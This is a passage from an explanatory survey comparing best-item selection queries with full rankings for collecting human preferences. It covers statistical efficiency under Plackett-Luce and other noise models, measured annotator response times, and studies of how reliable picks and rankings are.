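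Rank breaking also saves computation. Suppose an annotator marks the tenth-best of twenty items and sorts the others into better and worse without ordering them. The exact probability of this answer is a sum over all 362,880 possible orders of the top nine items. Rank breaking replaces that sum with ten comparisons.

How much information the learner loses by treating the pairs as independent depends on how it uses them. Hajek and colleagues proved that showing order n log n items is still enough after rankings are broken into pairs. They also studied a cautious version that splits a ranking of K items into K/2 pairs with no item in common, which are independent under the model. This discards much of the information, since a ranking of eight nearly equal items is worth 10.6 comparisons and the cautious version keeps four. Using all the pairs (28 for eight items) with equal weights works much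 better. For nearly equal items, this keeps 94% of the information at K = 4, 88% at K = 8, and never less than 75%. With selections of a fixed size, equal weighting loses no information.

The greater danger is overconfidence. If a learner treats the seven pairs from picking the best of eight items as seven independent answers, its error margins will be half as wide as they should be. With the 28 pairs from ranking all eight, the margins will be too narrow by a factor of 1.7. A learner that uses these margins to decide when to stop asking will stop too early.

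Pairwise models are also too sensitive to small changes when preferences are almost certain. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts an even contest between A and C. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the full Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley-Terry, although it is fragile too.

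### When larger sets make picking more efficient

If the annotators' errors do not follow the Gumbel curve, the other items no longer cancel out and the broken pairs give somewhat wrong scores, but they can still identify the best item. Saha and Gopalan showed in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) that this works if a better item wins more often than a worse one in every set, by a margin that grows with the difference in their scores. They proved this for several error distributions, including the normal, the uniform and the exponential. Their algorithm needs on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(K/\delta)$ selections, where ε is now a difference in scores, and top-m answers again divide this number by m.

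They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, but their proof uses collections with Gumbel errors. Larger sets could therefore still help under other kinds of noise, and they do when errors are normal. For each of the two distributions, the table shows how many pairwise comparisons with the same kind of noise one pick from a set of nearly equal items is worth.

| K | Gumbel errors | Normal errors |
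|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

This is because very large positive errors are more common under the Gumbel curve than under the normal curve, so the winner of a large set often wins by luck. Beating many rivals is therefore stronger evidence of quality under the normal curve. This advantage grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of K. It also depends on the extreme tails, the part of the curve we know least about, because the fit to human scores in the word study was worst there.

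In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Active Ranking from Multi-wise Comparisons*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2021) did not assume that items have scores. They assumed that each answer is correct with a fixed probability of two thirds, regardless of how many items the query contains or how similar they are. A wrong answer can be anything. The table gives the order of the number of queries, leaving out δ and very slowly growing factors.

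| Goal | Query | No errors | Two thirds correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best item | Selection | n/K | n/K |
| Best item | Ranking | n/K | n/K |
| Full order | Selection | n log n / log K | n log n |
| Full order | Ranking | n log n / (K log K) | at most (n/K) log(n/K) |

Under these assumptions, picking from larger sets makes it up to K times faster to find the best item. As in a tournament without errors, each reliable answer eliminates K − 1 items. Asking for rankings instead reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor, because every item still has to appear at least once, which takes n/K queries.

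Larger selection sets help recover the full order only when the answers contain no errors. Suppose two items are neighbours in the true order, such as the 40th and 41st. Swapping them changes the correct answer to a selection query only if they are the two best items in the set. Each selection query can therefore test at most one of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs, while a ranking can test many at once.

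Fixed reliability is a strong assumption. In a set of ten near-equals, a Plackett-Luce annotator picks the true best only about one time in ten. Ren and colleagues show that a learner can still get a reliable answer by repeating the query, as long as annotators pick the best item more often than any other by a clear margin. Among near-equals, that margin shrinks as the set grows, and the extra repetitions cancel the saving from larger sets. Their model suits sets with an obvious favourite, which is also when larger sets help under Plackett-Luce.

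### Choosing sets in advance or as the answers arrive

The results also differ in whether they let the learner react to earlier answers. Take 100 items with one best item of weight 1, a close rival of weight 0.9 and 98 poor items of weight 0.1. In the formula for finding the exact best item, the rival contributes 100 to the sum and the poor items together contribute about 121, for a total of about 221. A learner that fixes its sets in advance cannot single out the rival, so it has to examine all 99 other items as thoroughly as the rival, which raises the total to 9,900. Adapting to the answers therefore reduces the total by a factor of about 45 in this example, far more than switching from selections to rankings of ten does.

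Choosing pairs adaptively matters even more when the goal is an exact order. Ren and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, when pairwise answers are correct two thirds of the time, a learner needs on the order of n² comparisons if it chooses all its pairs in advance and n log n if it adapts. Again, this is because only comparisons between neighbours can settle the fine order, and a random pair is seldom a pair of neighbours. The n log n result from Hajek and colleagues applies to sets fixed in advance, but it is consistent with this because it concerns scores that are accurate on average, which can still leave many neighbours in the wrong order.

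When adapting is impractical, for example because all the annotators work at the same time, the learner can still choose its sets carefully in advance. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, choose sets of K items by *D-optimal design*, which minimises the volume of the remaining uncertainty under the Plackett-Luce model. Because even 100 items form 3.9 million sets of four, their algorithm considers only a random sample of the sets at each step.

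Theorists have had trouble proving that longer answers help in preference-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from people's comparisons. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the guarantees in earlier work, including that of Thekumparampil and colleagues, did not improve as answers got longer and sometimes got worse. This must be a weakness of the proofs, because under Plackett-Luce a learner could always ignore the lower places in a ranking.

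According to the summary in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee and colleagues proved that longer rankings reduce the number of queries needed if the learner chooses informative sets. They also found that splitting the rankings into pairs took less computation and gave better results in practice than fitting the full Plackett-Luce model. The second finding is surprising because, if the model is right, splitting a ranking can lose information but can't add any. But the loss is modest for short rankings, and pairs could still give better results if they are easier to fit or if the model is imperfect.

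## How long people take to pick and to rank

So far every query has counted equally, but annotators can pick the best item many more times in an hour than they can rank all the items. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured the difference by timing the same people on both tasks, which produced the average times given earlier.

### The word experiment

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, had an undergraduate degree and spoke English as their main language. After 22 people failed a check on the instructions, 101 remained. Each answered 25 selection queries and 25 ranking queries. Half started with selection and half with ranking, so that practice would not favour either task.

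In a selection query, participants picked the most positive word, and in a ranking query they dragged the words into order. The times also include adding the label or bar described earlier. The researchers didn't time picks of the most negative word, but assumed they would take equally long.

Five queries of each type were attention checks with an obvious answer, such as "happy" and "sad". The researchers left these out of the analysis and excluded anyone who got one wrong. They kept 1,648 selections from 83 people and 1,256 rankings from 63 people, with between two and eight words per query. The best-fitting straight lines, in seconds, were

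$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63K, \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41K .$$

| K | Pick | Pick, per word | Ranking | Ranking, per word | Ranking ÷ pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 s | 2.6 s | 8.5 s | 4.3 s | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 1.6 s | 17.3 s | 4.3 s | 2.7 |
| 8 | 9.1 s | 1.1 s | 35.0 s | 4.4 s | 3.9 |

Each extra word in a set adds seven times as much time to ranking the set as to picking the best word. Picking includes a fixed time of about four seconds, so the average time per word falls as the set grows. For ranking, the fixed time is indistinguishable from zero, and each word takes about 4.4 seconds whatever the size of the set.

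These lines describe averages, and individual answers varied widely. Set size explains only 11% of the variance in selection times and 37% in ranking times. The typical distance from the line was 3.3 seconds for a pick and 11.2 seconds for a ranking. Some of this spread presumably arises because some people are faster than others, which the regressions do not account for. We can use the lines to estimate the total time for thousands of queries, but not to predict how long one person will take on a single query.

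The researchers also checked whether people take longer to answer queries as learning progresses, since the program might move on to words that are harder to tell apart. They compared queries from the start of learning with queries from around the 200th and 1,000th rounds. After accounting for set size, they found no detectable difference in response time between these stages (p = 0.90).

The study's figure of 4.37 seconds for a plain label is less certain, because participants never answered label-only queries. The figure matches the average of the two lines at K = 1, so it is probably an extrapolation.

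### Straight lines or curves

Before collecting the data, the researchers wrote down two hypotheses for each task. For picking, one was *serial scanning*, in which people look at the options one after another and spend the same time on each, so the total time grows linearly with the number of options. The other was *Hick's law*, in which decision time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so doubling the set adds the same amount of time whatever its size. Psychologists found this logarithmic pattern in quick reactions, such as pressing the key that matches a light, where people know the options in advance. Annotators have to read a new list each time, which makes serial scanning more plausible.

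For ranking, they expected the time to grow linearly with K if reading takes most of the time. If people instead sort by comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of K.

A statistical test favoured the straight line for both tasks, with p-values of 0.00001 for picking and 0.00004 for ranking. The next table shows each fitted model's predictions. The last row is outside the tested range.

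| K | Pick, straight line | Pick, Hick's law | Ranking, straight line | Ranking, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 s | 4.9 s | 8.5 s | 11.4 s |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 6.8 s | 17.3 s | 16.4 s |
| 8 | 9.1 s | 8.6 s | 35.0 s | 36.6 s |
| 16 | 14.1 s | 10.5 s | 70.2 s | 117.2 s |

For up to eight words, the two models' predictions of picking time differ by less than half a second, and Hick's law explains nearly as much of the variance as the other model (9.7% against 11.2%). The p-values are small mainly because there are so many answers. They may also be too small, because each person gave about twenty answers and the standard version of the test treats all answers as independent.

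The comparison also leaves out some plausible models, such as K log K growth. The number of comparisons an efficient sorting method needs grows this way, and the curve is almost straight for K between two and eight. The straight line summarizes this range well, but it doesn't show how people sort, and the choice of model matters a great deal for longer lists.

Sauro, Atkins and colleagues tested longer rankings in *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?*, asking 541 people to drag between 4 and 30 items into order. The items were foods, animals, or things people do on the websites of phone companies and home improvement stores. The first ranking question in a survey took an average of about 7 seconds plus 5 seconds per item, close to the 4.4 seconds per word in the Prolific study. The quadratic model would predict almost 390 seconds for 30 items, but no question took longer than 172 seconds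 on average.

Their line explains 91% of the variance, compared with 37% in the word study, but they fitted it to the averages of 12 questions, which removes the differences between individuals. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that their participants were more predictable. People may also save time by comparing fewer items as the list grows, so a straight line doesn't prove that they sort a long list as carefully as a short one.

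### Reading, deciding and operating the interface

To predict times for other material, it helps to split the time per answer into reading the items, deciding between them and entering the answer. The table shows how the work grows in each part.

| Work | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to read, either question | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Comparisons for a pick | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Comparisons for a ranking | 1 | 5 to 6 | 16 to 28 |
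| Clicks for a pick | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Items to drag for a ranking | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

To pick the best item, an annotator can keep the best one so far in mind and compare it with each new item, which takes K − 1 comparisons. Repeating this for every place in a ranking takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, the higher number in the table. The lower number is the most comparisons the best sorting method needs. The last row is an average for a list that starts in random order, assuming the annotator drags no more items than necessary.

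With two words, picking and ranking require the same reading and comparison, but ranking took 3.2 seconds longer in the word study. Most of that gap must come from the dragging and the bar, which labels both words instead of one. Going from four to eight words adds 17.6 seconds to a ranking but only about 2.6 drags. Even at two seconds per drag, most of the extra time would go to reading and deciding.

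People can decide on an answer while they are entering it. Brucks and Levav compared sliders with buttons in surveys, in an experiment described by Stanford Graduate School of Business. People with sliders began to use them sooner but finished at about the same time, because they were still deciding as they dragged. People who drag items into order may also be thinking as they move them, in which case a faster interface would save less time than you would expect from the number of drags.

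This may be why Genter, García Trejo and Nichols (2022), in *Drag-and-Drop Versus Numeric Entry Options*, found no difference in time between two ways of entering a ranking. They randomly assigned 1,293 US Census Bureau employees to rank six work tasks by dragging them or by typing a number next to each. But 16% of the typing group skipped an item, used a number twice or typed one outside the range.

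People can take longer to decide even when the interface and the number of items stay the same. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had people vote on how a city should spend money on local projects. One group ranked all the projects by how much they valued them, and another ranked them all by value for money. The second group took much longer. They had to read each project's cost and weigh it against the benefit.

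The ratio between ranking and picking times therefore depends on the material. Short words take little time to read, so the extra comparisons and drags make up much of the total, and ranking takes several times as long as picking. The same should hold for simple images that people can take in at a glance. Large images may not fit on the screen together, though, and scrolling adds time to both picking and ranking. Letting people click the images in order of preference could make ranking faster than dragging does.

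With long texts, such as answers from a language model, reading can take most of the time for both picking and ranking. Suppose four texts take 30 seconds each to read and everything else takes as long as in the word study. A pick then takes 127 seconds and a ranking 137, only 8% more. If the annotator has to reread every text once to rank them, the ranking takes 257 seconds, about twice as long as the pick. The ratio therefore depends on how well annotators remember the texts.

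When reading takes most of the time, it makes sense to compare designs that show the same number of items. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) did this with descriptions of political candidates and budget proposals. For each topic, one group picked from six pairs and another ranked four sets of three, so everyone saw twelve descriptions. Ranking reduced the standard errors of the estimated preferences by 12 to 13%, about as much as recruiting 30% more people would. At the speeds of the word study, however, the four rankings would take 20 seconds longer than the six picks. That difference is large for short words but small if each description takes half a minute to read.

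### Surveys and ballots

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) gave 720 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, questions about sets of four countries, films or paintings. Workers either picked the top item, for example the country with the most people, or ranked all four. Some also predicted other workers' answers, again as a pick or a ranking. Workers took significantly longer when the prediction was a ranking than when it was a pick. When a question combined one pick and one ranking, they took about as long whichever of the two was the prediction.

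In *Rank-order Data*, a study by the survey company aytm, people took about 38 seconds on average to rank seven items and 88 seconds to compare the same items two at a time. For seven items, the line from Sauro and colleagues predicts a ranking time of 42 seconds and the line from the word study predicts 31, so the three times for a short ranking are roughly similar.

The difference in time between choosing and ranking is smaller for ballots. Fairstein and colleagues recruited about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers and gave each of them one of six kinds of ballot, with 10 or 20 projects. The fastest was the *approval ballot*, on which voters mark a limited number of favourites without ordering them, followed by choosing projects that fit within a budget (*knapsack voting*) and ranking all the projects by value. Dividing 100 points among the projects took longer, and ranking by value for money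 took longest. In *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, Rey and Maly (2023) summarise these results as all the formats taking a similar time except ranking by value for money.

The ballots differed less in time than the tasks in the word study, where ranking eight words took almost four times as long as picking one. Voters make several choices on an approval ballot, which takes more work than a single pick. They also had to find out about the projects and look at a map of the city whichever ballot they used, and these shared tasks made the total times more similar.

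Familiarity with the items makes an even larger difference. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 vote in Boston in which voters took a median of 61 seconds to approve four out of ten projects. Some of them then compared four pairs of projects by value for money. They already knew the projects from the official ballot, and took a median of 14 seconds, or 3.5 seconds per pair. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that comparing pairs also explains why judging value for money seemed easy in Boston and hard in their own study, where people had to rank the whole list.

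Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, analysed 121 real ballots from an online voting platform. Each extra project listed was associated with about 2.6 more seconds of voting time, and each extra project that voters could select with 4.7 more seconds. (The paper gives no unit, but only seconds are plausible.) A thousand extra characters of description were associated with only 5 more seconds, although reading them in full would take over half a minute. Voters evidently skim, so the length of a text is a poor guide to how long they spend reading it.

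They found no sign that ranking ballots took longer than approval ballots. This is weak evidence that ranking is fast, because only 13 of the official ballots in their collection used it and the cities had chosen their own formats. Voters also selected projects in the same interface as for approval, then put their choices in order. Most of these ballots limited them to a few projects, so the task was closer to a top-m query than to a full ranking.

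### What the clock leaves out

A question that takes longer does not always feel harder. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, workers gave all the formats similar difficulty ratings even though some took longer. *The Objectivity Illusion of Ranking Procedures* reports that people consistently found it easier to rank options than to choose one, because ranking made the decision feel more objective. In a pilot survey, 76 out of 100 people had expected choosing to be easier. The experiments concerned consumer decisions, where picking one option means giving up the others, so the result may not carry over to judging words or texts.

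Fatigue is hard to detect from response times because tired people may answer faster. Participants in the study by Sauro and colleagues ranked one list at the start of a survey and another at the end. According to the fitted equation, they were about 20 seconds faster the second time. (The article's summary gives 40 seconds, but 20 fits the overall average of 76 seconds better.) We can't tell from the times alone whether they had learned to use the interface or had stopped thinking so carefully.

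A drag-and-drop list makes careless answers especially hard to spot. In the Census Bureau survey, moving a single task recorded a ranking of all six. Someone who dragged one task to the top and left the rest in their random starting order therefore produced the same kind of data as someone who considered where each one belonged.

People are not always more likely to give up on a task that takes longer. Gelauff and Goel found that longer ballots took more time but did not have higher abandonment rates. In a few elections, they randomly assigned voters to a second, unofficial ballot. The knapsack version took longer than the ranking version, but fewer people abandoned it. They warn that the ranking ballot may have confused people because it looked so similar to the approval ballot they had just completed.

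Rejected answers also take up time. The word study excluded 18 of its 101 participants from the selection data and 38 from the ranking data. If we count every participant's time and assume that the excluded people worked at the same speed, a usable pick from four words takes 7.9 seconds and a usable ranking 27.8. The ratio of ranking time to picking time rises from 2.7 to 3.5. One wrong answer was enough to exclude someone, so a project with a more lenient rule would lose less time.

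Answering all 50 queries in the word study should take about 11 minutes according to the fitted lines, but the average session lasted about 20. The remaining time went to instructions, comprehension checks and presumably pauses between queries. This overhead matters most when each person answers only a few queries.

The time an answer takes affects the project's budget only if the pay reflects it. At two cents per answer, someone picking from four words at the average speed earns about $11 an hour, while someone ranking them earns about $4. To offer the same hourly pay, the project would have to pay 5.3 cents per ranking. If it pays the same for both, rankings look cheap only because annotators aren't paid for the extra time, which gives them a reason to rush.

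Flat payments also lead to very different hourly earnings for the same work. Participants in the word study earned a median of $10.60 an hour, with a standard deviation of $9.53. Hosseini and colleagues paid 50 cents for a survey that took about 15 minutes, plus another 50 cents for correctly recalling the last answer, or $2 to $4 an hour.

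## How reliable picks and rankings are

The comparisons so far assume that people rank as carefully as they pick. This assumption is hard to test because researchers measure answer quality in several ways, some of which favour one type of question.

### Measuring quality

| Measure | What researchers compare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers with a known correct answer | Hard or subjective questions, which have no known answer |
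| Test-retest consistency | One person's answers to the same question at two times | Mistakes that the person repeats |
| Agreement between annotators | Different people's answers to the same question | Whether people disagree because of errors or because of taste |
| Coherence | Answers with the order that a fitted model predicts | Real preferences that the model cannot represent |

These measures can give different results. If half of the annotators always prefer X to Y and the other half always prefer Y, everyone is perfectly consistent, but two people chosen at random agree only half the time. Someone who always picks the item at the top of the screen is also perfectly consistent if the order never changes, but their answers are worthless.

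Counting exact matches makes rankings look less reliable than picks, even when the annotator is equally careful in both tasks, because a ranking can differ in more ways. The Plackett-Luce annotator from the earlier example, for whom items A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, picks the best item 57% of the time but gives the full correct order only 38% of the time. Asked the same question twice, they repeat their pick 43% of the time and their ranking 25% of the time.

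A fairer measure for rankings is *Kendall's tau*, which gives partial credit:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. A value of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

### Why rankings could be worse or better

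Rankings may be less reliable than picks, partly because people may pay less attention to the lower places. They may be tired by then, or not care how the items they dislike compare. A single mistake in a ranking can also make several pairs wrong. If someone ranks eight items correctly except that they put the best one last, seven of the 28 pairs are wrong.

However, this slip corrupts a smaller share of the data than a bad slip in a selection. Someone who clicks on the worst of eight items by mistake gets all seven pairs wrong. The most damaging slip in a ranking is entering the whole list upside down, which reverses all 28 pairs.

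Rankings could also be more reliable than picks. People have to look at every item to rank them all, whereas someone making a pick may stop at the first good one. Extra items can also clarify a vague question by providing context, though this could help people picking from a large set too.

### The attention checks in the word study

Of the 101 participants in the word study, 83 passed all five attention checks for selection, but only 63 passed all five for ranking. If errors were independent, the error rate would be about 4% per selection check and 9% per ranking check.

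Every check contained only two words, so the difference in pass rates can't come from inattention to the lower places of a long list.

Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues required an exact match, which meant one correct label in a selection but two in a ranking, because of the bar. If all these decisions were equally likely to go wrong, the extra label alone would reduce the number who passed from 83 to about 75.

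The interface may explain some of the remaining gap. In two of the five checks, both words were negative, as with "terrified" and "worried", so the bar had to go at the end of the list. Two of the checks were also the first two queries, when people were still learning to drag words and move the bar.

The same people took both sets of checks, so the 83 who passed the selection checks and the 63 who passed the ranking checks are not independent groups. At least 45 people must have passed both. Even if only 45 did, 38 people passed only the selection checks and 18 only the ranking checks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The ranking task therefore led to more failures, but we can't tell how many came from careless judgement.

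The overlap also makes the remaining answers harder to compare. The people left in the ranking data passed a stricter filter, so they may be more careful on average than those left in the selection data.

### Asking people to rank the same items twice

Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, measured test-retest consistency within a single session. They asked 101 people to rank ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power, and then to rank them again. A separately recruited group of 100 people answered two rounds of best-worst queries about the same values, picking the most and least important value in each of 11 sets of five or six. Each value appeared six times per round, and its score was the number of times a person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important,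 divided by six.

The average tau between the two occasions was 0.47 for rankings and 0.69 for the orders derived from best-worst answers. Some participants saw different descriptions the second time, for example "helpful, honest, forgiving" instead of "benevolence". Among those who saw the same descriptions, the averages were 0.55 and 0.82. If we ignore ties, about 35 of the 45 pairs kept their order in the rankings and 41 in the best-worst results. When the descriptions changed, the averages were 0.31 and 0.41, so the wording of the items mattered about as much as the type of question.

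The comparison favours best-worst queries in two ways. First, participants made 22 choices on each occasion instead of giving one ranking, and the whole session took 8.6 minutes instead of 4.6. Combining two independent rankings per occasion would raise the tau of 0.55 to roughly 0.66, by a standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, and close less than half of the gap. Second, the researchers shuffled the list in the ranking task but kept the order of options within each best-worst set fixed, so a habit of favouring certain screen positions would have looked like consistency.

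In another experiment, 148 people did both tasks. When both tasks used the same descriptions, their rankings and best-worst results agreed with an average tau of 0.75. Given how consistent each method was in the earlier experiments, we would expect only about 0.65, so rankings may be somewhat more reliable than the first group's results suggest.

Rankings were least stable in the middle of the list. The value in first place changed for 54% of people, in sixth place for 81%, and in last place for 62%. With random answers, each place would change 90% of the time. If people simply paid less attention as they moved down the list, last place should have changed the most.

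Even equally careful choices would produce some of this pattern, because a middle item can move in either direction. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1, an annotator who ranks the items twice puts the same item first both times 43% of the time, second 35% of the time and third 46% of the time. Liang and colleagues also found that middle values had similar best-worst scores. When the descriptions stayed the same, the scores of the values people ranked first and second differed by an average of 0.40 and those of the last two by 0.38, while neighbours in between differed by only 0.11.

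How consistently people rank items may also depend on their age. Ratcliffe, Kaambwa and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Investigation of Ranking vs Best–Worst Scaling Generated Preferences for Attributes*, compared two ways of ordering aspects of quality of life. People either chose the best, then the second best and so on, or repeatedly chose the best and worst of those left. Adults under 65 were about equally consistent with both methods, but those aged 65 and over were less consistent with the first.

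### Three ways to order the same policies

Random assignment gives better evidence about the effect of the question. In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,935 Australian taxpayers about policies to reduce obesity. Each person saw 16 sets of three options. In each set, two options were policies that differed in type, tax cost and effect on the obesity rate, and the third was no new policy.

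The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three methods:

- **Best-worst:** pick the best option, then the worst of the two left.
- **Best-best:** pick the best option, then the better of the two left.
- **Ranking:** type 1, 2 and 3 under the options, in any order.

All three methods produce a full order of the three options, so the researchers could fit the same model to each group. They treated each order as two choices, one from three options and one from the remaining two.

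The table shows how consistent each choice was, measured by how strongly the policies' features influenced it relative to random error. The best-worst group's first choices have a value of 1, so a value of 0.5 means that the error was twice as large relative to the features' influence. The next column gives the extra tax per year that people would accept to lower the obesity rate by one percentage point.

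| Method | Choice | Consistency | Acceptable tax | Found it easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | Best | 1 (reference) | $5.77 | 63% |
| Best-worst | Worst of two left | 0.39 | $7.71 | 59% |
| Best-best | Best | 0.73 | $5.72 | 62% |
| Best-best | Better of two left | 0.73 | $6.69 | 49% |
| Ranking | First place | 0.69 | $5.44 | 69% for the whole ranking |
| Ranking | Second place | 0.61 | $6.40 | |

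People's later choices implied different preferences from their first ones. With the three groups combined, the acceptable tax was $5.61 based on first choices and $7.59 based on second choices. Huls and colleagues rejected the idea that both kinds of choice reflected the same preferences with different amounts of noise. The mismatch was smallest for ranking, with a test statistic of 187, compared with 508 for best-best and 860 for best-worst. The statistic would average about 34 if preferences were the same.

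First choices also differed between methods, although everyone saw the same options and had to identify the best one. The difference was statistically significant but probably small. With almost 47,000 first choices, the test could detect even minor differences, and the three estimates of acceptable tax were within 33 cents of each other, less than their margins of error.

The study found little sign that ranking made people choose their favourite more carefully. When the researchers fitted one set of preferences to the first choices of all three groups, they detected no difference in consistency, although the first choices in the table look most consistent in the best-worst group. No group was asked only to pick a favourite, so the study cannot show whether asking for more than a pick changes which item people pick.

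When people were asked for the worst option, consistency was only 0.39, but it rose by about 64% between the first set and the sixteenth, so they may have needed practice at rejecting options instead of choosing them. The researchers found no clear evidence of fatigue with any method.

Ranking was the most popular method. In the ranking group, 4% found the task difficult, while 14% of the best-best group found the second choice difficult. When the researchers described the other methods, 27% of the ranking group said they would have preferred best-worst and 36% said they would have preferred best-best. In the other groups, 38 to 41% would have preferred each alternative. Ranking three options is easy, so these results may not apply to longer lists.

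Huls and colleagues conclude that best-best, best-worst and ranking all make data collection more efficient than using first choices alone, but their estimate of the acceptable tax became more precise only with best-best. Adding the second choice reduced the standard error from $0.59 to $0.49 for best-best, and raised it from $0.48 to $0.51 for ranking and from $0.47 to $0.69 for best-worst. An extra choice can make an estimate less precise if it is noisy or reflects different preferences from the first.

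The researchers generally recommend asking only for the best option. If a project has a small budget or few possible participants, they recommend best-best or ranking over best-worst. The advice makes most sense for predicting what people will choose, since that depends on their first choices.

### Extra items as context

The argument that context helps comes from Canal and colleagues' study of similarity judgements. More than 7,000 Mechanical Turk workers answered 192,000 queries about 3,000 food images. For each query, they ordered some images by similarity to a reference image. The researchers counted the reference image in each query's size, so workers chose the more similar of two images in a "triplet" and ranked four in a "5-tuple".

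A strawberry tart shares an ingredient with a bowl of strawberries, but it is the same kind of dish as an apple tart. A worker who sees only those two options and is asked which is more like the strawberry tart has to guess which kind of similarity matters. Canal and colleagues suggest that showing more images can make the intended criterion clearer.

To test this, they used the answers for each set size to fit a map that places similar images close together. They then measured coherence as the average rank correlation between each answer and the order implied by the map. Answers to 5-tuples were significantly more coherent than answers to triplets (p = 0.007). Response times rose modestly up to tuples of seven (six images to rank) and more steeply after that.

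With over 80,000 answers for each size, even a small gain in coherence can be statistically significant. The gain may also have causes other than context. The researchers repeated one query in every batch of 25 and discarded the batch if the worker's two answers differed. A worker answering at random would pass this check half the time with a triplet but only 1 time in 24 with a 5-tuple. The filter therefore removed more careless workers from the 5-tuple data, which would make those answers look more coherent even if context had no effect.

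Each 5-tuple also gave the program three comparisons to fit, while each triplet gave one. More data can improve the map and make its predictions match the answers better, but it also lowers coherence by leaving the map less room to fit random errors. We don't know which effect was larger.

In a separate test, the researchers used the maps to predict answers to 1,200 triplet queries that they had left out of the fitting. For the same total answering time, maps built from 5-tuples predicted these answers better than maps built from triplets. This supports using larger sets for such images, but the improvement could come from more information per query as well as from more reliable answers.

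Context can also make answers from different sets harder to combine. If the other images determine whether people judge a tart by its fruit or its pastry, how similar it seems to the reference changes from query to query. This would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the logit rule assumes. People may then answer more consistently within each set but less consistently across sets.

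The labels in the word study could have a similar problem. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues assume that the label someone gives a word does not depend on the other words shown, but acknowledge that this may not always be true. For instance, some people might label "bad" as positive when it is shown with "terrified", because it seems mild by comparison.

### Are the lower places noisier, or is the model wrong?

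Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether people rank their less preferred options less reliably. They usually fit the Plackett-Luce model, also called the "rank-ordered logit" or "exploded logit". If the model is right, fitting it to people's first choices alone should give about the same results as fitting it to their full rankings, but with larger random errors.

Researchers often found that the estimates changed with the number of places they included from each ranking. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this finding back to Chapman and Staelin (1982). Hausman and Ruud then observed in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987) that the estimates often shrank towards zero as they added lower places. We would expect this if people made larger errors when choosing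 between options they liked less, and many economists accepted that explanation.

Yoo (2012), in *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data*, offered another explanation, that the errors might not follow the Gumbel curve. Yan and Yoo tested this idea by simulating people who formed one noisy impression of each option and sorted the options by these impressions, with as much care at the bottom of the ranking as at the top. The estimates stayed the same at every depth when the errors followed the Gumbel curve, but shrank as they had in real surveys when the errors were normally distributed.

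One of their examples has a strong, a middle and a weak option, with true scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. The errors are normal, with the same variance as in the standard logit model. The table shows how often one option beats another in a direct comparison, how often it does so in rankings where the third option comes first, and how often a logit model fitted to first places predicts it will.

| First place | Contest for second place | Direct comparison | In the rankings | Logit prediction |
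|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Middle beats weak | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Middle | Strong beats weak | 89% | 83% | 91% |
| Weak | Strong beats middle | 73% | 65% | 74% |

The better option wins second place less often than it would win a direct comparison. For example, when the middle option comes first, the annotator has usually judged the strong option less favourably than normal, which also lowers its chances against the weak one. The memoryless property described earlier cancels this effect if the errors are Gumbel. If they are normal, a logit model fits the closer results as extra noise in the second choice.

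When Yan and Yoo estimated the noise separately for each place in the ranking, the second choice looked about 1.5 times as noisy as the first. In another simulation with five options, the second, third and fourth choices looked about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 times as noisy. A standard test for inconsistent ranking wrongly found inconsistency in 78% of samples of 500 people ranking three options, and in about 95% with five. With Gumbel errors, the test's false positive rate was 5%, as intended.

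In *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing the logit model with a *probit* model, which assumes normally distributed errors. They argue that lower places may seem unreliable because the wrong model was used, rather than because ranking takes mental effort.

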